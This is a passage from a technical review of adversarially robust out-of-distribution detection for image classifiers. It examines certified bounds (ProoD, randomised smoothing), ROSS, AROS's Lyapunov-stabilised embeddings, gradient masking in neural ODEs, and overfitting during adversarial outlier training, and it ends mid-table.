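The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the confidence is at most 1/K + q_max · (K − 1)/K, where q_max is the largest q within the radius. With ten classes and q_max = 0.3, the bound is 0.37, whatever an attack does to the classifier's output. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, which are applied to outliers during its training, while the classifier is trained with ordinary outlier exposure.

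| ID data | Test outliers | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

ProoD classifies 94.99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost the same as an ordinary network, and it detects unperturbed outliers about as well as outlier exposure does. Its detection performance under attack is already close to the guaranteed minimum, so a stronger attack could lower it only slightly. But the guarantees are weak, especially when CIFAR-100 is the ID data.

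Meinke and colleagues report that the guarantees also extend to a radius of 8/255, about three times the training radius. But at a practical threshold, one that accepts 95% of ID images, neither ProoD nor any other method they tested could guarantee a useful limit on the share of attacked outliers it accepts.

ProoD has a second guarantee that doesn't depend on whether an input resembles the training outliers. As an input's values grow without limit in almost any direction, ProoD's confidence provably falls to 1/K, whereas in ordinary ReLU networks confidence tends to rise towards 1. Pixel values in real images are bounded, so this guarantee adds little protection against altered photographs.

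### Randomised smoothing and its L2 bound

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier F with G, whose output is F's average over copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. G changes gradually because nearby images have similar clouds of noisy copies. Franco and colleagues use this to bound confidence for any network, without special training. If G's confidence p on an image is above 1/2, then

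confidence after the attack ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

for every L2 perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.6, the radius is 0.063 and the limit is 0.80. Once p exceeds about 0.66, the limit is above 1 and therefore useless.

The condition p > 1/2 also excludes low-confidence outliers, which a detector handles best, but the proof doesn't need this condition. The proof shows that G's confidence can rise by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of L2 distance, whatever its starting value. With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore raise a confidence of 0.2 to at most 0.52.

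The bound applies to G, not F, and nobody can compute G exactly. A detector estimates G from many noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability and takes a lot of computation.

DISTRO combines this idea with ProoD's design. A diffusion model denoises the image in a single step before classification, and a separate discriminator provides an L∞ certificate on outliers. DISTRO's certificate for ID images covers only their predicted class, so it doesn't stop an attacker from making the detector reject them.

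### ROSS and empirical smoothing

ROSS needs neither outliers nor retraining. It adds noise to an image 25 times, computes an existing detector's score for each copy and takes the median, m. It also measures instability, d, as the median distance of the scores from m. Here a high score means ID. With T as the median score that 95% of held-out ID images exceed, the final score is

min(T, m) + max(0, m − T) · (1 + 0.05/d)

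Suppose T is 0.6 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If d is 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other, their final scores are 1.8 and 0.9. ROSS thus gives more stable images higher scores, but only if they already look ID.

Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the six OOD datasets that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used for HALO. The best version of ROSS had an AUROC of 0.591 under ID-side attacks at 8/255 and 0.588 under OOD-side attacks, compared with 0.355 and 0.179 for the detector it builds on and about 0.78 and 0.80 for HALO. ROSS is therefore much less robust than the best adversarially trained detector, but unlike ATOM, it is almost equally robust to attacks on either side. Stoica and colleagues do not report results for attacks on both sides at once.

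Their main attacks follow the gradient of the underlying score instead of ROSS's own, which could make ROSS look more robust than it is. To check this, they attacked ROSS directly at 4/255 by averaging gradients over noisy copies. This attack was weaker, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher out of 100. They tested only one radius and a version with five copies, so a better attack is still possible.

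ROSS has no training radius, but the amount of noise plays a similar role. For one underlying score, noise of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.912 on clean images and 0.189 under an OOD-side attack at 8/255. Noise of 0.1 lowered the clean AUROC to 0.847 and raised the AUROC under attack to 0.543. Increasing the noise to 0.25 lowered both, to 0.588 and 0.505.

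## AROS, trained without outlier images and tested on larger and different perturbations

Like ROSS, AROS (adversarially robust OOD detection through stability) trains without outlier images, but its reported robustness is far higher. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.882 on clean images and 0.801 under a two-sided attack at 8/255. HALO, which trains on attacked outliers, scored 0.489 on the same pair under an attack of the same size. AROS also kept most of its AUROC under 15 image corruptions, an L2 attack, and an attack twice as large as 8/255. If these figures are right, robustness can transfer widely without training on outlier images. But they all come from the paper that introduced AROS, and some are hard to explain unless the attacks missed damaging perturbations.

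### From attacked images to stable features

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Hossein Mirzaei and Mackenzie Mathis train AROS in four steps:

1. They train a classifier on ID images altered by a ten-step PGD attack in L∞ and remove its last layer. The remaining network, the backbone, turns an image into a list of features.
2. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each ID class and draw random points from it. Points in the low-likelihood regions become artificial outliers.
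3. They train a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) on the ID features and the artificial outliers. It treats a list of features as the starting position z(0) of a moving point, whose velocity is given by a small network h, so that dz/dt = h(z). The output is the position after a time T = 5.
4. They add a layer with orthogonal weights, which keeps the two classes far apart. It converts the final position into probabilities for ID and OOD, and the OOD probability is the score.

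A setting called β controls how unlikely an artificial outlier must be. According to the paper's appendix, the default of 0.001 keeps only points less likely than 99.9% of the ID training features. For a single normally distributed feature, these points lie more than about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean.

AROS uses an attack only in the first step of training. That attack alters ID images to cause a wrong class label, whereas the test attacks alter both ID and OOD images to change the OOD score. AROS's results therefore reflect some transfer to a different kind of attack, even when the norm and budget match those used in training.

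### How stability shrinks a perturbation

A resting point of the ODE is a position where h(z) = 0. It is stable if the motion carries nearby points back towards it. With one feature and a resting point z*, the simplest example is

dz/dt = −k · (z − z*)

If an attack moves the starting position away from z* by p, the displacement at time T is p · exp(−kT). At T = 5, less than 1% of the displacement is left if k = 1, and 61% is left if k = 0.1. If k = −0.1, the displacement grows by 65%.

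With many features, stability depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ. A resting point is stable if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts. This holds if every diagonal entry is negative and larger in absolute value than the absolute values of the other entries in its row combined. For example, the matrix with rows (−2, 0.5) and (0.3, −1) meets this condition, and its eigenvalues are about −2.13 and −0.87.

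AROS encourages the same property with the following loss, averaged over ID features and artificial outliers:

CE(B(z(T)), y) + ‖h(z(0))‖₂ + 0.05 · exp( Σᵢ ∂hᵢ/∂zᵢ ) + 0.05 · exp( Σᵢ [ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ| − |∂hᵢ/∂zᵢ| ] )

B is the final layer, and y is the correct label, ID or OOD. The second term keeps the features close to resting points. The third rewards negative diagonal entries, and the fourth rewards diagonal entries that outweigh the rest of their rows. In the paper, the third term has the opposite sign, which would reward instability. This is probably a misprint, because according to the text, these entries should be negative, and the trained model's eigenvalues moved in that direction.

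Mirzaei and Mathis prove that if every clean input is a stable resting point, inputs perturbed by less than some distance δ return to it. But the proof doesn't give the size of δ, and the inputs return fully only in the limit of infinite time. The loss also doesn't guarantee stability, because it sums over the rows, so a strongly stable row can offset an unstable one. AROS therefore has no certificate, unlike GOOD, and the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks.

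### Results at the main budget

The table gives AROS's AUROC under two-sided attacks at 8/255. PGD used 1,000 steps and ten random starts. Adaptive AutoAttack is a variant of AutoAttack that adjusts its starting directions to the defence.

| ID data | OOD data | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.652 |

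The PGD results are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.018. The next-best detector, RODEO, scored 0.378 and 0.290 under PGD. FPR95 also changed little under attack. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AROS accepted 39.3% of clean CIFAR-100 images and 45.2% of attacked ones.

AROS's robustness varied less between OOD datasets than ATD's or RODEO's. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC under PGD ranged from 0.801 on CIFAR-100 to 0.864 on SVHN. When the ID and OOD classes came from the same dataset, its AUROC fell to 0.695 for CIFAR-10 and 0.582 for CIFAR-100.

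Network size doesn't explain AROS's lead. The main version uses a very large WideResNet, but a version with a ResNet-18, the kind of network HALO used, still scored 0.744 on attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The attack was effective against at least one other detector, reducing ATD to 0.371 on this pair, close to the 0.350 that Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured. If AROS's results are too high, the cause is probably specific to AROS.

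### An unclear training budget

The AROS algorithm, as written, trains with a perturbation budget of 4/255 for low-resolution images and 8/255 for high-resolution ones. The tests use the reverse, with 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. If those training values are correct, the main CIFAR test allows perturbations twice as large as those in training.

A mistake is more likely. The description of the datasets also mislabels CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as high-resolution when it assigns them 8/255, so the algorithm may have the two labels reversed. The results at 8/255 are therefore not reliable evidence that robustness transfers to a larger budget, but an attack at 16/255 exceeds the training budget for CIFAR whether or not the labels are reversed.

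The test budget for ImageNet is also uncertain. In the main results, AROS scores 0.692 on Textures at 4/255. A later comparison of final layers gives 0.692 at 8/255 and 0.716 at 4/255. The other two OOD datasets in that comparison show the same conflict, so one set of budget labels must be wrong.

### Larger L∞ attacks and L2 attacks

The appendix contains tests at other budgets and in L2. All the attacks in the table are two-sided.

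| Attack | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against LSUN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.743 |
| L∞, 2/255 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.722 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 0.831 | 0.875 | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.801 | 0.864 | 0.824 | 0.670 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 0.703 | 0.784 | 0.726 | 0.582 |
| L2, 128/255 | 0.816 | 0.871 | 0.837 | 0.674 |

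Doubling the L∞ budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered AROS's AUROC on the first pair by 0.098. ATD's AUROC fell by almost twice as much, 0.190, when the budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, although that figure is an average over other datasets.

Any detector's AUROC must fall to 0.5 or lower by 128/255, where an attacker can turn every image grey, and should reach zero if the perturbation is unlimited. AROS's decline is consistent with this and steepens slightly above 8/255. If AUROC kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 0.5 at about 33/255. Mirzaei and Mathis plot results up to 32/255 for the two CIFAR pairs, but their tables stop at 16/255, where AROS is still above chance. This check is meant to show that the attack can defeat AROS at some budget, and the tabulated results don't show that.

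On CIFAR, the L2 attack did slightly less damage than the L∞ attack at 8/255. Croce and Hein's L∞-trained classifiers showed the same pattern, so this result is plausible. But it comes from a weaker attack and doesn't mean that AROS is more robust in L2.

The ImageNet results are harder to explain. The L2 budget was only 64/255, the same weak attack as in Khan and Krawczyk's test. If the score depended equally on every value of a colour image of the usual 224 × 224 pixels, an L∞ attack at 4/255 would move it about 24 times as far as this L2 attack. Yet AROS's AUROC on Textures fell from 0.783 to 0.705 under the L2 attack and only slightly further, to 0.692, under the L∞ attack. The gap between the two attacks was just as small on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and on LSUN.

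The score may depend mainly on a few hundred of the image's 150,528 values, or the L∞ attack may have done only a small part of the damage it could have. AROS's AUROC on LSUN also rose from 0.680 to 0.690 when the L∞ budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. A thorough attack on a fixed network could not cause that rise, though it is small enough to be variation between runs.

### Image corruptions

The corruption tests don't depend on gradients, so a failed attack can't inflate the scores. Unlike ATOM's tests, they corrupt both ID and OOD images. AROS averaged 0.818 over 15 corruptions with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 0.679 with CIFAR-100. CATEX, which uses CLIP but no adversarial training, was next best at 0.749 and 0.610.

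Mirzaei and Mathis overstate the lead by comparing the 0.818 with VOS's 0.725 instead of CATEX's 0.749. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, corruption lowered AROS's AUROC by 0.064 from its clean value, compared with 0.083 for ATD and 0.134 for CATEX. RODEO's fell by only 0.046, but its clean AUROC was 0.756.

About three-fifths of AROS's lead over ATD came from Gaussian noise, fog and altered contrast. On shot noise, a grainy distortion caused by the random arrival of light, ATD did better than AROS (0.792 against 0.765). AROS has an advantage on corruptions overall, but it is much smaller than its advantage under attack and varies with the type of corruption.

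### Where AROS's robustness comes from

Mirzaei and Mathis replaced one component at a time and repeated the test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

| Version | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the stability loss | 0.814 | 0.176 |
| Ordinary instead of adversarial training of the backbone | 0.901 | 0.567 |
| Ordinary instead of orthogonal final layer | 0.856 | 0.673 |
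| Random noise as artificial outlier features | 0.853 | 0.765 |
| Food-101 images added as outliers | 0.904 | 0.816 |

The stability loss accounts for most of AROS's robustness to attack. Without it, an adversarially trained backbone, artificial outliers and an orthogonal layer together scored only 0.176 under attack. Other classifiers trained for stability also did well when Mirzaei and Mathis used them as detectors. SODEF, whose loss AROS uses, scored 0.653 with OpenMax under attack, compared with 0.278 for an adversarially trained classifier.

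The choice of artificial outliers mattered much less for AROS than for RODEO. Replacing them with random noise lowered AROS's AUROC under attack by only 0.036, whereas using noise as training outliers in RODEO's one-class test lowered it from 0.702 to 0.152. AROS's results were also similar for every β from 0.001 to 0.1, but at β = 0.5, where many artificial outliers lie among ordinary ID features, its AUROC under attack fell to 0.530.

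Adding real outlier images to AROS's training raised its AUROC under attack by 0.011 to 0.015 on each of the six dataset pairs tested. Mirzaei and Mathis added features from food photographs without attacking the images first, so this small gain doesn't show that adversarial outlier training has little to offer. AROS remains untested with attacked outliers that are close to the in-distribution data.

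### Why a stable ODE can hide its weaknesses

A gradient is masked when an attacker can't get a useful direction from it even though a damaging perturbation exists. Stability can cause this as a side effect. In the one-feature example, the factor exp(−kT) that shrinks a perturbation also shrinks the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small value is still usable, but with k = 25 and T = 5 the factor is about 10⁻⁵⁴, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. As in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests of GOOD and ACET, PGD then can't show whether the score is flat over the whole perturbation budget or only near the image.

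The ODE solver can also mask gradients. Many solvers adapt the size of their time steps to an estimated error, so a small change in the input can change the calculation. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu et al., 2020) studied image classifiers containing ODEs that are stable by design. On CIFAR-10, a network with one such ODE block and no adversarial training classified 62.35% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at about 8/255. A network of comparable design trained with TRADES reached 45.24%.

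Huang and colleagues then found that adaptive solvers interfered with PGD but did not stop the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective, or SPSA, which estimates a direction from changes in the output without using gradients. They concluded that the robustness of ODE-based networks comes mainly from masked gradients. They tested DOPRI5, an adaptive Runge–Kutta method of order 5, among other solvers. AROS also uses a Runge–Kutta method of order 5, but the AROS paper doesn't specify whether its steps are adaptive.

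SODEF's own tests contain similar warning signs. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Song and colleagues added SODEF's stability layer to a fixed TRADES classifier. Their published code includes the combined model's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under separate L∞ attacks at 8/255.

| Attack | Uses gradients | TRADES | TRADES with SODEF |
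|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Yes | 56.08 | 70.90 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Yes | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| FAB, targeted | Yes | 54.18 | 82.92 |
| Square Attack | No | 59.12 | 62.21 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | Partly | 53.69 | 57.76 |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and DLR is an objective based on differences between the network's raw outputs. Of the individual attacks, Square Attack reduced accuracy the least for TRADES alone but the most for TRADES with SODEF, against which FAB became almost ineffective. SODEF appeared to add 15 percentage points of accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy, but it added four against AutoAttack as a whole.

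Attacks that bypassed the ODE were also effective. When Kang, Song and colleagues ran AutoAttack on TRADES alone and gave the resulting images to the combined network, accuracy was 61.94%, lower than under any single direct attack. SODEF may still improve robustness, but by far less than it appeared to under the first attack.

### Which checks AROS passed

Mirzaei and Mathis ran several checks that could reveal masked gradients. AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered AROS's AUROC only from 0.801 to 0.789. This is the best evidence against masking, but the paper gives only the combined result, so Square Attack can't be compared with the gradient-based attacks as it can for SODEF. The test also left out the DLR attacks because they need more than two classes, and targeted DLR was the most damaging gradient-based attack against SODEF.

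They also transferred attacks from other models at 16/255, using DTA, DeCoWA and SASD-WS. AROS's AUROC on the first CIFAR pair stayed between 0.823 and 0.847, well above the 0.703 under direct attack. Transferred attacks that did more damage than the direct one would have been strong evidence of masking, but these attacks were weak. DHM, a detector with no adversarial training, kept AUROCs of 0.601 to 0.729 against them, although a direct attack at half the budget reduced its AUROC to 0.018.

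The result for the ordinarily trained backbone is the strongest reason for doubt. The stability layer receives only features, so it cannot tell an OOD image from an ID image if an attack gives them the same features. Ordinary training does little to prevent an attack from changing features this much, and ATD's AUROC fell to 0.029 with an ordinary feature extractor. Yet AROS kept an AUROC of 0.567 without adversarial training at any stage, more than HALO reached on the same pair with attacks on both ID images and outliers. Either the stability layer removes perturbations that the backbone has already amplified, or PGD failed to find damaging perturbations.

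Attacking the backbone alone could help decide between these explanations. An attacker would alter each OOD image until its features matched those of an ID image, do the reverse for ID images, and then pass the altered images through all of AROS. This attack needs no gradients from the ODE. No such test has been found, nor has any independent re-test of AROS, although its code and trained models are public.

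## Overfitting during adversarial outlier training

A detector trained on attacked outliers may fit those images, or the attack on them, so closely that its robustness doesn't carry over to anything else. Adversarially trained classifiers have a related problem. After a certain point, more training makes them less robust on new images. It is unknown whether this happens to HALO and ATD, because their papers don't report AUROC under attack by epoch, and both methods choose a saved network in a way that could hide a decline. There is slightly better evidence that attacked outliers can make a detector more robust in one score and less robust in others, but this effect appears on only one of two ID datasets.

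### Robust and catastrophic overfitting in classifiers

Ordinary neural networks can often fit their training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found robust overfitting in adversarial training. After a certain point, the robust loss (a classifier's loss on attacked images) kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images.

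The remedy is early stopping, which uses a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from before the robust test loss rises. Early stopping reduced the error on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4% for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L2 attacks of radius 128/255. With early stopping, the original PGD training method matched the best methods of the time. The effect seems closely tied to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the network's weights.

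Training with one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, a separate failure in which the classifier suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD but still resists the one-step attack. The same could happen to a detector. Suppose an outlier's OOD score is 0.8 on the clean image, 0.1 after a change of 4/255 and 0.8 again after 8/255. A single step of 8/255 misses the low score, but PGD with steps of 2/255 can reach it and get the outlier accepted.

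Botschen and colleagues train and test their adversarial outlier exposure with single-step attacks, so their published results could not reveal this failure. HALO trains with ten-step attacks, so robust overfitting is the more likely problem there.

### What a detector could overfit

A detector can overfit in more ways than a classifier, because its training also involves outliers and an OOD score. Its AUROC on new images under attack could peak and then decline over the epochs, as in robust overfitting. It could also overfit to the training outliers, detecting attacked versions of those images but missing attacked versions of others. Or it could overfit to the score attacked during training, and lose its robustness when detection uses a different score.

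A low AUROC on new outliers is not enough to show overfitting. ALOE does badly on new outliers at a perturbation size of 8/255, but this would be overfitting only if it did much better on the outliers it trained on.

### How checkpoint selection can hide a decline

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO for 50 epochs and chose the final network by adversarial validation, a form of early stopping for which they cite Rice and colleagues. The validation used the same ten-step attack as training. They don't state which measure they used to choose the network, but it was probably accuracy on attacked in-distribution images, because the attack maximises the change in the classifier's output.

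The invented figures below show what such a choice could hide.

| Epoch | Accuracy, attacked ID images | AUROC under attack, training outliers | AUROC under attack, new outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 47% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 49% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 48% | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy would keep the network from epoch 40, which has an AUROC of 0.57 on new outliers. A reader who saw only that result would not know that the AUROC peaked at 0.61 and ended at 0.52. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on new outliers would keep epoch 30 and hide the decline completely. Both are reasonable ways to produce a good detector, but readers need the AUROC on new outliers throughout training to see whether the detector overfits.

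Different measures may not peak at the same point. Megyeri (2023) found in *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning* that the robustness of linear classifiers converged much more slowly than their accuracy, and that the best strength of regularisation, which discourages overly complex solutions, was very different for the two. Linear classifiers are far simpler than HALO, but the result is a reason not to use one measure as a stand-in for another.

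For ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the discriminator for 20 epochs and kept the version that did best with SVHN as the OOD data. OpenGAN, the earlier detector ATD is based on, also selects its discriminator on a validation set because adversarial training of a generator and discriminator is unstable. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't state whether they attacked the SVHN images during selection. If they didn't, the version they kept could come from after robustness had peaked. Even if they did, robustness on SVHN's house numbers could keep rising while robustness on near-OOD photographs fell.

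Selection on SVHN could also inflate later results on it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ATD with its public code and tested it on SVHN and four other datasets. With TinyImageNet as the ID data, ATD's clean AUROC was 0.784 on SVHN but averaged 0.521 on the other four. This is only weak evidence of a selection effect, because OSAD, which trains without outliers, also did better on SVHN (0.687 against 0.530). The paper doesn't report whether SVHN remained the validation set.

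Comparisons between methods also depend on how each method's checkpoint is chosen. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe a consistent training set-up but used public code for ATOM, OSAD and ATD's discriminator. If adversarial validation picks better checkpoints than that code does, part of HALO's lead comes from early stopping.

### Whether ATD overfits to MNIST

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that ATD's unstable training overfits it to MNIST, where its AUROC is unusually high. But ATD can't have memorised the digits, because its training outliers came from Food-101 in the original version and TIN597 in the re-test. The suggestion makes sense only in the looser sense that training may have made ATD rely on some cue that is strong in MNIST, such as a plain background.

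Unstable training is a doubtful explanation even for that, because it would probably have made the results vary more than they did. ATD's two-sided AUROC on MNIST was 0.902 in the original paper, 0.955 in the re-test, and 0.959 when the re-test added extra data.

A detector without a generator also did better than ATD. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a HAT classifier to detect outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the features. This detector's two-sided AUROC on MNIST was 0.943, compared with 0.863 for ATD. HAT trains only on ID images, so a detector can score very high on MNIST without a generator or training outliers. ATD's feature extractor is also a HAT network and may already separate digits from photographs.

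A general sensitivity to digits can't explain ATD's success on MNIST. ATD was selected on SVHN, which also contains digits, but its two-sided AUROC on SVHN was only 0.376 in the re-test.

Results on the other datasets in the original paper are a better hint that ATD fits its training outliers. The table compares ATD's two-sided AUROC at 8/255 with that of HAT with OpenMax, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

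| Test outliers | HAT with OpenMax | ATD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.441 | 0.937 | 0.496 |
| MNIST | 0.452 | 0.902 | 0.450 |
| Birds | 0.320 | 0.690 | 0.370 |
| LSUN | 0.458 | 0.690 | 0.232 |
| Places365 | 0.438 | 0.607 | 0.169 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.406 | 0.470 | 0.064 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.012 |

ATD's large advantage on Flowers may arise because Flowers, like Food-101, contains colour photographs in which a single subject often fills the frame. But MNIST looks nothing like food, and the smallest differences are on the two near-OOD datasets, so distance from the ID data may matter more than resemblance to the training outliers. ATD's AUROC on held-out food photographs would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

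### More ID data and longer training

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained ATD and HALO with 500,000 additional ID images, 50,000 for each CIFAR-10 class. The table compares the two-sided AUROC at 8/255 in the standard set-up and in this one.

| Test outliers | ATD | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.350 → 0.447 | 0.489 → 0.494 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.406 → 0.523 | 0.574 → 0.556 |
| SVHN | 0.376 → 0.542 | 0.619 → 0.646 |
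| Textures | 0.460 → 0.559 | 0.706 → 0.727 |
| Places365 | 0.388 → 0.517 | 0.550 → 0.532 |
| MNIST | 0.955 → 0.959 | 0.771 → 0.694 |

ATD improved on all five photographic datasets with the additional images, even though these were all ID. A mismatch between training and test outliers therefore can't fully explain its weakness in the standard set-up. ATD's feature extractor may have overfitted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which would be harder with 500,000 more.

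The improvement could also come from the new network, the longer training (400 epochs instead of 50), the larger batch size, or the averaging of the network's weights over the course of training, which can itself improve performance on new images. No comparison changes only the amount of data.

Much of HALO's fall on MNIST after longer training could be chance, though it looks like overfitting. Under an ID-side attack, its AUROC on MNIST in the new set-up was 0.779, almost the same as its three-run average in the standard set-up, so the apparent fall comes from an unusually good first run. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, MNIST results varied so much between runs that Lyons Keenan and colleagues left MNIST out of those experiments.

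The same applies to HALO's two-sided average over all six datasets, where the new figure of 0.608 is below the main comparison's 0.618 but slightly above the ablation's three-run average of 0.604. On the five photographic datasets, the average clean AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.936, while the two-sided AUROC barely changed. So HALO's extra training mostly helped on clean images, but adversarial validation could have removed any decline late in the 400 epochs.

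### Robustness in one score but not another

OSAD trains against attacks that change the predicted class of an ID image. It adds a network that reconstructs the clean image from the attacked one, and a task that trains the classifier to handle transformed images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an attack on the classifier, similar to the one in OSAD's original evaluation, and with an attack on the OOD score of ID images.

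| Detector | Clean AUROC | AUROC, classifier attacked | AUROC, detector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.918 | 0.837 |

OSAD seemed almost unaffected until the attack targeted its OOD score. ATD, which trains against attacks on its own score, was much less affected by this kind of attack. OSAD may have overfitted to the classifier attack, or classifier attacks may be a poor way to change any detector's score. The classifier attack reduced OSAD's classification accuracy to 41.9%, compared with 77.7% under the detector attack. The comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, which would show how much of the difference comes from the attacks themselves.

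ALOE provides a more direct test, because its training attacks the softmax output but other scores can also be computed from its network. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis distance and a relative version, which subtracts the distance to the average of all ID images. The table gives AUROC under a two-sided attack at 8/255 for three networks, all trained on attacked ID images.

| ID data and score | No outliers | Clean outliers | Attacked outliers (ALOE) |
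|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 0.174 | 0.285 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 0.232 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| CIFAR-10, relative Mahalanobis | 0.151 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 0.085 | 0.157 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.108 | 0.255 | 0.264 |
| CIFAR-100, relative Mahalanobis | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.078 |

On CIFAR-10, training with outliers improved the softmax score but made both distance scores less robust, and attacking the outliers during training made the distance scores even less robust. This pattern would be expected if training overfit to the attacked score. On CIFAR-100, however, attacking the outliers lowered the softmax AUROC and slightly raised the Mahalanobis AUROC. ALOE's softmax score also had no advantage on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, where it reached 0.373, compared with 0.406 for the Mahalanobis distance. All of these figures are below chance, so the differences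 between them provide little evidence about which score would work in practice.

Robustness in the softmax need not extend to the energy score, because adding the same number to every raw output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by that number. Suppose an outlier gives raw outputs of 1 and 1 for two classes. Both probabilities are 0.5, and the energy is −1.69. If an attack raises both outputs to 5, the probabilities are still 0.5, but the energy falls to −5.69, which makes the image look more ID. The outlier losses of ALOE and HALO don't change, so they do nothing to prevent this shift.

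Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO with seven scores, but their attack could miss this weakness. HALO's average two-sided AUROC was 0.627 with energy and 0.618 with the softmax. According to their appendix, the attack makes the softmax output roughly uniform, so shifting all the raw outputs together doesn't help it. An attack on the energy itself might lower the energy AUROC further. They acknowledge a similar problem with the relative Mahalanobis distance, whose AUROC of 0.596 may also be too high.

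Megyeri tested detectors more thoroughly by attacking four scores and measuring how well each detection score withstood the attacks. The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and RATIO's published networks. Attacks on OOD images worked best when they targeted the score used for detection. Megyeri concludes that training and detection should use the same score.

The thesis rates detectors by their minimax AUROC. It finds each detection score's lowest AUROC across all attacks, then selects the score with the highest minimum. Suppose softmax detection has an AUROC of 0.55 when the attack targets the softmax and 0.70 when it targets the energy, while energy detection has 0.75 and 0.40. The minimums are 0.55 for softmax and 0.40 for energy, so softmax is selected and the minimax AUROC is 0.55. Energy would look better if the only attack targeted the softmax.

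### What sharpness-aware training adds

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) tried to improve adversarial training by making the loss less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. Their detector, SaGD, trains on attacked ID images and uses no outlier images. Its OOD score is the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest ID training image.

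Sharpness is the largest increase in the loss L that a small change δ in the weights θ can cause:

sharpness = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) − L(θ)

At each training step, SaGD moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Suppose two solutions have zero training loss, and the loss at a distance w from them is 50w² for the first and 2w² for the second. With ρ = 0.1, their sharpness, meaning the rise in loss at distance ρ, is 0.5 and 0.02, so the method favours the second, flatter solution. Flat solutions often do better on new data, so sharpness-aware training might reduce overfitting.

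The table shows what this step added on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets. SaGD's training uses the Jitter attack, which adds noise to the classifier's output while searching for a perturbation that moves the output away from the correct label. FGSM is a one-step attack, while FAB and Carlini–Wagner search for small perturbations that change the label.

| Attack | FPR95 without the step | FPR95 with the step | AUROC without the step | AUROC with the step |
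|---|---|---|---|---|
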